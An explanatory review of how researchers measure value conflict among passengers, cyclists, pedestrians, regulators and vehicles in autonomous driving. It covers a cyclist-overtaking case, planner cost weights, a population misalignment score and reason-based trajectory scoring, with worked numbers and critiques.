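# Measuring value conflict between passengers, pedestrians, regulators and others in autonomous driving

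## The parties, the choices and the meaning of value conflict

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software, either for a whole trip or within set limits of road, weather and speed. The people it affects have different stakes in how it drives. Passengers want to arrive, cyclists and pedestrians want room, and the authorities who write traffic law want drivers to obey it. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several ways to represent these stakes and measure how much they conflict. Most of the conflicts are small ones that a human driver settles without noticing.

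### A cyclist on a road with solid lines

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented one such case to 18 specialists in automated driving. A passenger is riding to an important meeting at the office and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its speed. The road has solid double yellow lines, which cars may not cross from either side. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. There is no safe passing zone in sight, and the opposite lane is empty.

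*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), from the same Delft group, describes what each party wants in a case like this. The passenger wants to arrive as fast as possible. The cyclist wants to ride safely and comfortably, which depends on how much space the car leaves and how long it stays close behind her. The regulator wants cars to keep the roads safe by following the rules, which here means staying in the lane.

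The car can follow the cyclist closely, which obeys the law but makes the passenger late and keeps a vehicle right behind the cyclist for the whole road. It can follow from much further back, which lets the cyclist relax but still makes the passenger late. It can pass wide in the empty lane, which suits the passenger and probably the cyclist but breaks the law. Or it can squeeze past within its own lane, which saves time and obeys the law but leaves the cyclist less room. None of these options gives all three parties what they want.

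The specialists who predicted that the car *will* stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Only one specialist, who had a background in the legal side of automated driving, said that it *should* stay behind. Several thought it should cross the line and overtake. They also mentioned people the story leaves out, such as the drivers stuck behind the car. A robotaxi would add another party, the company that operates it and is responsible for what it does.

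### How a motion planner picks

The motion planner is the software that generates possible trajectories and chooses one. A trajectory is a planned path, with speeds and times, that the vehicle could follow over the next few seconds. Designs vary, but many work roughly like this. Sensors estimate where everything is, and a prediction module estimates where the cyclist and any other traffic will go. The planner combines short standard movements into many candidate trajectories, discards those that the vehicle cannot physically follow or that would end in a collision, and scores the rest. The trajectory with the best score goes to a controller, which turns it into steering, acceleration and braking. The process then repeats with new sensor data.

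Everything of moral interest happens in the cost. The planner that Suryana and colleagues use adds up four parts:

cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × smoothness + w₃ × obstacle clearance + w₄ × traffic rules

Each weight *w* is the influence that the developer gives to a concern, which need not match how much any party cares about it. If w₄ is high enough, the planner ranks every path across the double line below any path behind the cyclist, and the car follows her to the end of the road. With a lower w₄, the same software overtakes. Lowering w₃ brings the planner's preferred path past the cyclist closer to her. Probably nobody decided how much of a cyclist's room a smoother ride is worth, and an engineer may have just tuned the weights until the driving looked right. The ratio between the weights still sets that trade-off. In the earlier version of this planner, clearance and rule-keeping did not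 have separate weights, so a developer could not make the car stricter about the line without also changing how it treated obstacles.

The factors missing from the sum matter as much as those in it. Path length is the closest term to the passenger's hurry. No term measures how long the car has been following the cyclist, so her unease at being followed effectively has a weight of zero.

Developers cannot avoid these conflicts by choosing the car's actions some other way. A planner that never breaks a traffic rule favours the regulator in every conflict with the passenger. A planner that learns from human drivers copies how they resolve such conflicts, good and bad. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) cites research in which drivers' willingness to yield varied from place to place and discriminated by age, race and income. Several of the 18 specialists expected a human driver to lose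 patience, take over and overtake. Handing over control looks more promising, but it works only where there is a driver, and someone still has to set how long the car holds back before the handover.

The car will do exactly one thing, so the conflict gets settled one way or another. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) call such machines "implicit ethical agents", a term they take from the philosopher James Moor. The machines' actions have ethical consequences, and their designers constrain them to avoid the bad ones, but nothing in the software represents ethics as such. Noah Goodall made a similar point in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (first published in 2014). Even a simple manoeuvre requires the vehicle to judge whether a risk to itself and to others is acceptable, which Goodall counts as an ethical decision that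 human drivers will not be able to oversee.

### What counts as a value conflict

A value conflict arises when every available action sets back something that at least one party legitimately cares about. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as a situation where every option compromises some relevant value.

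The word "available" makes the conflict depend on the road as well as the people. If there were a legal passing place a hundred metres ahead, the car could wait a few seconds with little loss to anyone. "Legitimately" excludes wishes with no claim on the car, such as a passenger's wish to frighten cyclists. The definition does not say who decides which wishes are legitimate, and that turns out to be hard. A conflict can also be mistaken. If the software predicts that the cyclist will ride straight on for miles when she is about to turn off, Rakow and colleagues would call the conflict believed rather than actual, since a solution that suits everybody exists.

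A value conflict arises when people want different things and the car cannot satisfy them all. A passenger wants speed and a cyclist wants space on any road, but where there is a wide, separate cycle track, both can have what they want. A method that records only what people want, without accounting for what the car can do, will therefore count conflicts that do not exist.

Values can also conflict within one person. The cyclist may want the car behind her gone but also dread being passed. The passenger who is anxious about the meeting presumably does not want to frighten anyone to get there. Diaz-Piedra, Liedo and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal challenges of automated driving*, studied how experts and lay people prioritise privacy, autonomy, safety, security, performance and costs in realistic traffic scenarios, which makes sense only because the same person can care about all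 six. A person's priorities may also change between trips. In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account of the work by Rakow and colleagues, a passenger puts punctuality above saving fuel on the way to an important meeting but may reverse that order on a leisure trip. A single fixed number for what the passenger wants would then be wrong for one of the two trips.

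Value conflict is different from harm. A car that trails a cyclist for three kilometres injures nobody, but there is still a value conflict. A car whose sensors miss a pedestrian in broad daylight may kill her without any value conflict, because stopping would have suited everyone. United Nations guidelines compare automated vehicles with a model "competent and careful" driver in situations such as another car cutting in. Suryana and colleagues call these situations ethically straightforward, since all parties gain when the crash is avoided. Crash statistics, however good, are therefore a poor measure of value conflict, since a fleet could have an excellent crash record and still regularly crowd cyclists.

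In the interviews, nearly everyone treated safety as non-negotiable, but specialists used it to argue for opposite actions. One said the car should stay behind the cyclist to avoid a risky manoeuvre. Another said it should overtake, because a car travelling at cycling pace disrupts the traffic around it and creates its own risk. These two specialists share an end and disagree about the means. In principle, counting the crashes and near misses under each policy could settle their disagreement. Some disagreements are even easier to settle because they depend on a fact that anyone can look up. For example, one specialist expected the car to overtake, saying that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist who is riding below 10 miles per hour.

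Data cannot settle a disagreement about ends. No measurement will show how many minutes of a stranger's time a metre of clearance is worth. The regulator's objection to crossing a no-crossing line is partly about means and partly about ends. The line is mostly a means of preventing head-on collisions, and a visibly empty lane would remove that part of the objection. But some of the specialists also valued lawful driving because it makes a car predictable to others and because the public expects it, and those reasons still apply when the lane is empty. Any measure that combines disagreements about means with disagreements about ends will overstate how much of the conflict is about values.

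### From crash dilemmas to routine driving

For years the ethics of autonomous vehicles was mostly about dramatic choices modelled on the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (first published in 2016) describes how writers on automation replaced the tram with a car and the bystander with the car's software. In Himmelreich's version, a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car must either run the person over or hit the wall and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine, a large survey, collected the public's answers to such choices.

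Himmelreich grants that there are good reasons for using such cases. They isolate one consideration at a time and get students arguing. They have also revealed that people approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives but do not want to ride in one.

The usual objection to these dilemmas is that they hardly ever happen. The European Commission's expert group made a version of it in 2020, in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, calling them rare and neither the only nor the most urgent issue in vehicle safety. Himmelreich rejects rarity as an argument, and he seems right, because rare events happen over enough kilometres and the software will do something when they do.

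His own objections are more fundamental. A trolley case requires a collision that nobody can avoid and a vehicle that can still control whom it hits, and these two conditions are hard to meet together. At low speed the vehicle may have time to choose, but a passenger who hits the wall will probably be hurt and not killed, so the two harms are no longer equal. At a speed that would surely kill the passenger, the vehicle probably has no room left to steer. The cases also assume that outcomes are certain, whereas a real vehicle has only probabilities to work with. Finally, they focus on what one person would do, when the actual problem, which he calls political and not moral, is how a society whose members disagree should settle on a rule for everyone.

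Himmelreich proposes replacing the tunnel case with a crosswalk where the view is poor. A human driver slows down by feel, but software needs an exact instruction for how much to slow, given the chance of a pedestrian at that hour and the car close behind. Himmelreich calls this the challenge of specificity. He adds a challenge of scale. One driver's habits at crosswalks make little difference, but a setting in a fleet's software governs every vehicle that runs it at every crosswalk, so small differences add up to a sizeable number of injuries and deaths. Braking harder makes the crosswalk safer but slows traffic, and somebody has to choose the balance for the whole fleet.

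Routine driving also raises the question of who gets hurt. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that it constantly redistributes risk among road users. They draw on the idea of "statistical trolleys", from a reply by Bonnefon and colleagues. The chance of a crash in any single pass is tiny, but over a million passes some crashes will happen, and the car's usual position helps determine who is in them. Krügel and Uhl give the example of a self-driving car travelling between a cyclist and another car, where moving away from the cyclist means moving closer to the other car. The middle position gives the fewest collisions overall in their set-up, but it also distributes risk in a particular way, which is not obviously fair if the other car has five people in it.

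This reply is partly convincing. It shows that the crash dilemma and the wide overtake differ in degree, since the outcomes are certain in the first and uncertain in the second. But a principle that works for certain outcomes may fail for uncertain ones, so the reply does not show that the old dilemmas are a good guide to the new cases. It also leaves out part of what is at stake behind the cyclist. Swinging into the opposite lane moves some crash risk from her to the passenger and anyone coming round the bend, but being late and breaking a traffic rule are not crash risks.

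### Five approaches and three disputes

Researchers have approached these conflicts in at least five ways. Kierans and colleagues score misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents hold incompatible goals, scaled by how much the agents care about those goals. Suryana and colleagues score a manoeuvre from 0 to 1 by how well it serves each party's reasons, and have the car search for a new path when a score drops too low. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares the risk that each trajectory would put on each road user, combining the probability of a collision with the harm it would do. Rulebooks rank driving rules by priority, so that a lower rule matters only when choosing between trajectories that tie on all the higher ones. Rakow and colleagues search for conflicts while the vehicle is still being designed, by modelling encounters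 and presenting the problematic ones to the people affected.

They disagree about whose preferences should determine the numbers or the order of the rules. They also disagree about whether anyone can trust a single score for a piece of driving when it combines so much. The third dispute is whether to address the conflicts robotaxis meet in daily service by measuring better on the road or by changing what the vehicle can do and where it operates.

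## Counting incompatible goals in a population: the misalignment score

The most general of the five approaches comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Driving is only one of its examples. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) argue that whether an AI system is aligned depends on the person and the issue, so it is a mistake to call a system simply aligned or misaligned. In their example, Facebook's AI is largely aligned with the company's shareholders on raising the company's value, but may be misaligned with some of them on their own use of social media.

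Alignment in this model is a relation among many people and machines that varies by issue. A passenger and a cyclist can agree completely that the car must not hit anyone and still disagree about how long it should wait behind the bicycle. Kierans and colleagues call such pairs "strange bedfellows" because they may agree on one issue and disagree on the rest.

Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2022) first presented the idea at a machine-learning workshop and left fuller testing for later. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) published a version with the same title at AAAI, a large AI conference. It contains the simulations and the driving case described below.

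### A model of controversy

The mathematics of the misalignment score comes from work on public opinion. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, 2017) treats controversy as relative to a population, which explains how many scientists can insist that there is no controversy over climate change while the public disagrees about it. The paper defines "contention" as the chance that two people drawn at random from a group hold conflicting stances on a topic. People with no stance conflict with nobody. Pew Research Center polls had put the same questions to about 2,000 American adults and 3,700 American scientists, so the researchers could score each group separately. Climate change was contentious among the public but not among the scientists.

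If a population is split between two conflicting stances and a share *s* holds one of them, the chance that two people drawn at random hold different stances is 2 × s × (1 − s). This chance is at most 0.5, so the 2017 model divides it by 0.5 to get a contention score from 0 to 1. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, which gives a contention of almost exactly 1. In Gibraltar, 95.9% voted to remain, so the chance of drawing a conflicting pair is 2 × 0.959 × 0.041, or about 0.08, and the contention is 0.16.

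Contention alone does not separate Brexit from an argument about the colour of a dress. In 2015 people disagreed about whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold, and an online poll about it gives a contention of 0.88. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, therefore added importance, the share of the population that the topic affects. They multiply contention by importance to get a score for controversy.

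They tested the product by using it to pick out controversial Wikipedia articles. It scored 0.660 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, a very small gain over an existing measure's 0.649. The better argument for the model is that anyone using it must first say whose disagreement they are counting.

Kierans and colleagues, who include Dori-Hacohen, kept the random draw but replaced stances with goals and added machines to the population alongside people. Each agent now assigns an importance to each matter. They also stopped dividing by the maximum, so a large population split evenly between two opposed camps scores about 0.5 in their model and 1 in the older one.

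### Building the score

An *agent* is any person or machine with goals. In the example of the cyclist on the road with solid double lines, the agents include the passenger, the cyclist, the regulator and the car. A *problem area* is one matter on which agents hold goals, such as whether to cross the line or how much room to leave the cyclist. An agent holds at most one goal in each area, and an agent with no goal in an area conflicts with nobody there.

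Each person can hold only one goal per area, so Kierans and colleagues handle conflicting goals by splitting the area. Someone who wants to eat a cookie but also wants to eat less sugar has one goal about the experience of eating a cookie and another about consuming sugar. Similarly, a passenger who wants to be on time but does not want to frighten the cyclist would hold one goal about arrival and another about following distance. Kierans and colleagues conjecture that such a split is always possible, but leave testing this to future work.

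Each pair of goals then gets a *conflict value*, *c*, from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive ones. Kierans and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the two goals are incompatible. The order of the goals doesn't affect the value, and it is 0 for two agents with the same goal.

Only *c* in the formula depends on what the car can do, so whoever applies the score has to set it again for each road. For the passenger's speed and the cyclist's clearance, *c* might be near 0 beside a separate cycle track and near 1 on a narrow road with a no-crossing line.

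The next step is to draw two different agents at random and ask how likely their goals are to conflict. That is the same as averaging *c* over every possible pair:

misalignment in one area, before weighting = sum of c over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Every agent is equally likely to be drawn, so one regulator counts as much as one pedestrian. The formula could easily give some agents a better chance of selection, but Kierans and colleagues advise against this because they think the model's practical value lies in aligning AI more fairly.

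So far a dispute over something trivial counts as much as a dispute over someone's life. To correct this, each agent has a *weight* from 0 to 1 in each area, which records that agent's own concern for the matter. (It is not the influence that a developer gives to the agent, as in a motion planner's cost.) The model multiplies the conflict value of each pair by the geometric mean of the two weights, which is the square root of their product:

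contribution of a pair = c × √(w₁ × w₂)

The geometric mean stays closer to the smaller weight than the ordinary average does. If the cyclist's concern is 0.9 and the passenger's is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is only 0.3. If either weight is 0, the pair contributes nothing. Kierans and colleagues chose it partly so that a disagreement counts for less when one side hardly cares about it. That makes sense for finding disputes, but less sense for finding people whose strong concerns meet indifference. With the weights included, the result is the chance of a clash weighted by how much the two agents care, so it is no longer strictly a probability.

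Finally, the model takes the plain average over all the problem areas. For *m* areas:

misalignment score = (1/m) × sum over areas of [average over pairs of c × √(w₁ × w₂)]

An agent's weights do not have to add up to 1, so an agent can give every area the maximum weight, which a planner that has to choose a single path cannot do. Kierans and colleagues tried requiring the weights to add up to 1, but found that the scores then depended more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities.

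### The most divided population

A score is hard to read without knowing how high it can go. Suppose that *n* agents divide evenly among *k* goals, that any two different goals are mutually exclusive, and that everyone has a weight of 1. Draw one agent. Of the n − 1 agents left, n − n/k hold a different goal from the one drawn. The chance of a conflicting pair is therefore

(n − n/k) / (n − 1) = [(k − 1)/k] × [n/(n − 1)]

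As the population grows, n/(n − 1) approaches 1 and the score approaches (k − 1)/k. The limit is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. Small groups can score higher. Two agents with opposed goals score 1, because their only pair conflicts, and four agents split two against two score 0.67.

For a given number of camps, the score is highest when the camps are equal in size. In a large population, the chance that two randomly chosen agents have the same goal is the sum of the squares of the camps' shares, which is smallest when the shares are equal. With a 90–10 split, that chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the misalignment score is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

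Very different populations can also have the same score. A population deadlocked between two goals, with half holding each, scores 0.5. So does a population with a clear majority, in which two-thirds hold one goal and one-sixth hold each of two others.

Kierans and colleagues ran five simulations of artificial populations, changing one or two variables in each. When they assigned goals at random, the scores varied widely in small groups and settled near (k − 1)/k as the number of agents rose towards 100. Adding more problem areas of the same kind did not change where the scores settled. Among 1,000 agents, the score peaked when the goals had equal support and fell as one goal became dominant. Reducing one group's weight to zero in an area with two goals eliminated the misalignment there, but the effect on the overall score shrank as more areas were included in the average.

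The simulation of conflict values matters most in practice. Populations with the same average conflict had similar scores, whether conflict was severe in one area and mild in the others or moderate in all of them. The simulation results all follow from the formula, so they are more a check on the algebra than evidence about how people disagree.

### The driving case

Kierans and colleagues set their driving example in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public competition for self-driving software. They used scenario 17 from the competition, which CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* describes as an encounter with an obstacle or unexpected entity on the road that the vehicle must avoid by emergency braking or another manoeuvre. In their example, the entity is a pedestrian.

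The case has two types of agent, the autonomous vehicle and the pedestrian, and eight problem areas, each corresponding to an event that the competition penalises. Both types want to avoid all eight events but weight them differently. The last column of the table below gives the geometric mean of the two weights, which is also the score for one vehicle and one pedestrian in that area when the conflict value is 1.

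| Event to avoid | Vehicle's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at an unsuitable speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
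| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

For the pedestrian collision, the calculation is √(0.50 × 0.99) ≈ 0.70. The average across all eight areas is lower, at 0.21, because the pedestrian barely cares about the other seven. The pedestrian collision accounts for about two-fifths of the total.

Kierans and colleagues estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves and derived the vehicle's weights from the competition's penalties. The derivation is easy to reconstruct from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. A vehicle starts each route with a penalty factor of 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle or 0.80 for running a stop sign. In all eight areas, the vehicle's weight equals 1 minus the coefficient, which is the share of its score that it loses for one such event. By this measure, hitting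 a pedestrian matters two and a half times as much as running a stop sign. That may be a workable rule for ranking competitors, but it is an odd way to decide how much each event should matter to a car's driving.

The competition has since changed its penalty formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + the sum of the infractions' coefficients), and the coefficient for hitting a pedestrian is now 1.0. A single pedestrian collision still halves the factor, and any other single infraction lowers it by nearly as much as before. Weights based on the share of the score lost would therefore leave the average at 0.21. Using the new coefficients directly as weights would raise it to about 0.28, even though the car, pedestrian and road are the same.

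The conflict values are assumptions too. Kierans and colleagues try values of 0.5 and 1, assuming that the vehicle and pedestrian may clash over how to avoid each event. A value of 1 gives the highest score that the weights allow. But both agents want to avoid each event, and the model's own rule gives two agents with the same goal a conflict value of 0, so taken literally, the case would have no misalignment.

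They then filled a simulated world with 1,000 agents and varied the proportion of vehicles from none to all. Two vehicles never conflict in this world, and neither do two pedestrians, so only mixed pairs count. With 500 of each, the chance of drawing a mixed pair is

2 × 500 × 500 / (1,000 × 999) ≈ 0.50

Multiplying by 0.21 gives a population score of about 0.11, the highest the case produces with these weights in a population this large. When vehicles make up a tenth of the population, the score is about 0.04. Halving the conflict value halves every score. To find out why the scores were so low, Kierans and colleagues raised all the weights to 1, and the highest score rose to about 0.5. They concluded that the low scores come from the many areas with low weights.

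A vehicle and a pedestrian who meet on the road have the same dispute whether they are scored as part of the population (0.11) or as a pair (0.21), so the low population score is not reassuring about their encounter. The population score also averages over pairs of pedestrians, who have nothing to dispute. For the pedestrian collision alone, the evenly split population scores about 0.35.

Kierans and colleagues also point out that the score would fall if the car gave less weight to avoiding collisions with other vehicles and objects, because the pedestrian cares little about those. A car built that way would probably have more collisions. They do not see this as a failure of the model, because the pedestrian's priorities are different. The population leaves out the people who would mind most, those inside the car and in the other vehicles.

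### Adding a passenger and a regulator

Kierans does include a passenger in a plain-language article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished in 2025. He writes that if an accident seems likely, a pedestrian might want the car to slam on the brakes while a passenger might prefer it to swerve. The example below puts numbers on that disagreement and adds a regulator. The numbers are invented and do not come from a survey or the published case.

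There is one problem area, how to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and four agents:

- The pedestrian wants hard braking and has a weight of 1.0.
- The passenger wants a swerve and has a weight of 0.8.
- The regulator wants the car to brake in its lane and has a weight of 0.9.
- The vehicle's software favours hard braking and has a weight of 0.5.

Hard braking and braking in lane are nearly the same, so their conflict value is 0.1. The value is above zero because a car that brakes as hard as it can may drift out of its lane. Hard braking and swerving have a value of 0.8, while swerving and braking in lane have a value of 0.9 because a swerve usually means leaving the lane. Four agents make six pairs.

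| Pair | Conflict value | Geometric mean of weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger and regulator | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Pedestrian and passenger | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Passenger and vehicle | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Pedestrian and regulator | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Regulator and vehicle | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Pedestrian and vehicle | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 2.15, and dividing by the six pairs gives a score of 0.36. The three pairs that include the passenger account for more than nine-tenths of the score. If the passenger also wanted hard braking, it would drop to 0.04. The table of pairs is more informative than the total because it shows that the passenger disagrees with the other three parties, and that persuading or overruling the passenger would end nearly all of the conflict. Someone who sees only 0.36 might think that all four parties mildly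 disagree with one another.

A developer could also use the example to compare designs. Software that favours swerving would match the passenger's goal but conflict with those of the pedestrian and the regulator, raising the score to 0.46. Software that favours braking in lane gives a score of 0.37. Every input is a guess, so the gap between the two braking designs is too small to mean much, but the swerving design is clearly worse on these numbers.

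The score also depends on who is in the street. If two more pedestrians with the same goal and weight join the first, the number of pairs rises from six to fifteen. Pairs of pedestrians contribute nothing, and the score falls to 0.25. The passenger is now at odds with more people, but a larger share of the population agrees. A measure of division should fall in this case, though that may surprise a reader who thinks the score measures how much is at stake.

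### What the score is for

Kierans and colleagues suggest three uses for the score, and comparing contexts is the one they demonstrate best. Besides the driving case, they describe a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation software. When the customer orders groceries, the three have roughly compatible goals, and the score is 0.09. Late at night, the software steers her towards clearance goods she does not need, and the score for household items is 0.42. Most of the increase comes from the conflict between the customer's wish to avoid impulse buying and the software's goal of maximising the bill, which is rated 0.9 for household items and 0.1 for groceries. They chose these numbers too, but the comparison makes sense because the agents stay the same and only the type of purchase changes. A robotaxi operator could compare a school street with a ring road in the same way, provided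 it used the same list of parties and problem areas for both.

The score can also help developers balance the parties' interests. Kierans and colleagues suggest that developers could change parts of a system to lower its score, or train AI on the preferences of several groups at once. In driving, this would work best while a company is still deciding what its software should favour. The score describes a group of agents, not a trajectory, so before a planner could use it to choose between two paths, someone would have to turn each path into a goal with its own conflict values.

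The most ambitious proposal, in the appendix to Kierans and colleagues' paper, is for policies that would require new frontier AI models to reach certain alignment scores on a set of problem areas and preference data. A similar rule for cars would have to fix the population and the list of problem areas as well as the threshold. Otherwise a company could improve its score by adding areas nobody cares about, since each one lowers the average misalignment.

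All three uses need real data about goals and weights. Kierans expects surveys to provide this data for people, but he considers the goals of today's large language models much harder to discover because their inner workings are opaque. A motion planner with an explicit cost function is easier, since an engineer can read its weights in the code, but it is less clear how to put those weights on the same scale as a pedestrian's survey answers. The model also describes a single moment, so priorities that change from trip to trip need repeated measurement.

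Kierans and colleagues want to extend the model to corporations and nation-states, and to apply it to existing simulations of many interacting agents. For cases where people's stated preferences do not fully reflect what they want, Kierans writes that his group is working on ways to align AI with experts in moral philosophy. That would change whose goals go into the formula, but the formula could stay the same.

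## Scoring a manoeuvre by each party's reasons

Researchers at Delft University of Technology calculate how well a path that the car could drive serves each party. The misalignment score instead describes the goals of a group of people and machines before the car acts. With the Delft method, nobody has to guess a conflict value for each street, because the planner only generates paths that the road and traffic allow. Each party also gets its own number, so an engineer can see whose interests a manoeuvre sets back, and by how much.

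### The tracking condition

The method quantifies a philosophical idea called meaningful human control. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), an earlier version of the group's interview study, traces the idea to the debate about automated weapons. Critics feared that such a weapon could kill civilians and leave nobody responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping a machine under meaningful human control, summarised in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant humans. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for the behaviour lead back to at least one person.

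Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, uses "reasons" broadly, with examples that range from respecting regulations and getting home to overtaking and steering. The people with reasons do not have to be in the car. A regulator who banned crossing the line years ago has a reason that the car may or may not respond to. A car that always stays behind the cyclist does what the regulator wants but does not respond at all to the passenger's or the cyclist's reasons.

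The tracking condition is a requirement for designers, but it includes no measurements. It also leaves open what the car should do when the reasons conflict. Suryana notes that earlier philosophical work offered general rules for ranking reasons but illustrated them mostly with hypothetical cases.

### Turning a reason into a number

The Delft group gives each reason a score from 0 to 1 at every moment of the drive. The cyclist case has three parties with one reason each. The papers call the regulator the "policymaker" and the passenger the "driver". Every score starts at 1 and falls exponentially once the car crosses a threshold. Suryana and colleagues chose this shape because people's sense of risk seems to change quickly past a certain point, and they based the thresholds on studies of cyclists and drivers.

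- The regulator's score is 1 while the car is on its own side of the road. On the other side it is e^(−0.2 × metres over the line), which gives 0.82 at one metre.
- The passenger's score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that it loses about 18% of its value every second.
- The cyclist's score is the product of a safety part and a comfort part. The safety part is e^(−0.2 × (8 − distance in metres)) when the car is within 8 metres. The comfort part starts to fall after the car has spent 5 seconds that close.

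(The first paper prints the safety part with a sign reversed, which would push it above 1. The later papers correct this.)

All three reasons now depend on things a car can measure, which improves on a cost function with no term for the cyclist's unease at being followed. But the passenger's curve depends on how long the car has been close behind the cyclist rather than how late the passenger will be, and it returns to 1 whenever the gap exceeds 12 metres. A car that crawls along 13 metres behind the cyclist to the end of the road therefore gets a perfect score for all three parties, even though the passenger misses the meeting. Adding a term for expected arrival time would fix this.

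### Replanning when a score falls too low

Suryana and colleagues first used these scores to supervise an ordinary motion planner. The supervision software calculates all three scores at each time step and triggers a search for a new path if any falls below 0.7. It does not average the scores, so a high score for the regulator cannot offset a low score for the cyclist.

In a simulation, the planner ran with and without supervision. Without supervision, the car stayed in its lane behind the cyclist, slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The regulator's score stayed at 1, the passenger's fell to zero, and the cyclist's fluctuated but declined overall. With supervision, the passenger's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, which triggered a new search. The car then crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist's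 and regulator's scores dipped during the pass, but all three scores were back at 1 afterwards.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve value conflicts. It signals that the current path may no longer serve one of the parties. However, their remedy favours the passenger over the regulator, because when the passenger runs out of patience, the system can replan with a lower penalty for crossing the line. Dropping back to 13 metres would also have restored the passenger's score, without breaking a rule, but it would not have got the passenger to work on time.

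The threshold matters as much as the curves. Suryana and colleagues point out that a low threshold delays the response and a high one makes the car replan too often. A single threshold of 0.7 is also much stricter for the cyclist than for the regulator. On the cyclist's curve, any distance below about 6.2 metres scores less than 0.7. No car can leave that much room when passing on an ordinary two-lane road, so every overtake breaches her threshold, whether it is considerate or reckless. On a road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores just above 0.70 on the regulator's curve, so it could stay there indefinitely without triggering a new search on the regulator's behalf.

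### One score for a whole trajectory

The supervision system can tell the planner to look for another path, but not which one to take. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, developed a score for comparing candidates. The calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate the score for each reason at each moment of the trajectory.
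2. Average it over time to get one number, *F*, for each reason.
3. Combine each party's reasons, using weights *α* that add up to 1 and represent how much that party cares about each of them.
4. Combine the parties, using weights *w* that also add up to 1 and represent the influence given to each party. Then multiply the result by a balance term, *B*.

In one line:

trajectory score = B × sum over parties of [w × sum over reasons of (α × F)]

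The balance term is there because ignoring a party altogether would violate the tracking condition. It compares the weights *w* with an ideal set, normally equal weights:

B = [1 − D ÷ √(sum of squared ideal weights)] × (smallest ratio of a weight to its ideal)

*D* is the root-mean-square difference between the actual and ideal weights. With equal weights, *D* is 0 and the smallest ratio is 1, so *B* is 1. If any party's weight is 0, the smallest ratio is 0, so *B* is 0.

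The published example does not match this formula. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, D is 0.189, the square root is 0.577 and the smallest ratio is 0.6. That gives

B = (1 − 0.189 ÷ 0.577) × 0.6 ≈ 0.40

but Suryana and colleagues report 0.487. Their number appears if the division by 0.577 is left out, since (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 ≈ 0.487. Either the printed formula or the calculation is wrong. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, presented the method at a conference in Singapore that December. The corresponding chapter of Suryana's dissertation, from June 2026, still has both the formula and 0.487, so the discrepancy stands.

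B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every candidate's score by the same number. The error therefore does not affect which trajectory wins, but neither does B itself, which is a more serious problem. If a developer gave the passenger 98% of the influence and the other two parties 1% each, B would be about 0.006 and every score would be tiny, but the passenger's favourite would almost certainly still come first. If a party's weight is exactly zero, every trajectory scores zero and the method cannot rank them.

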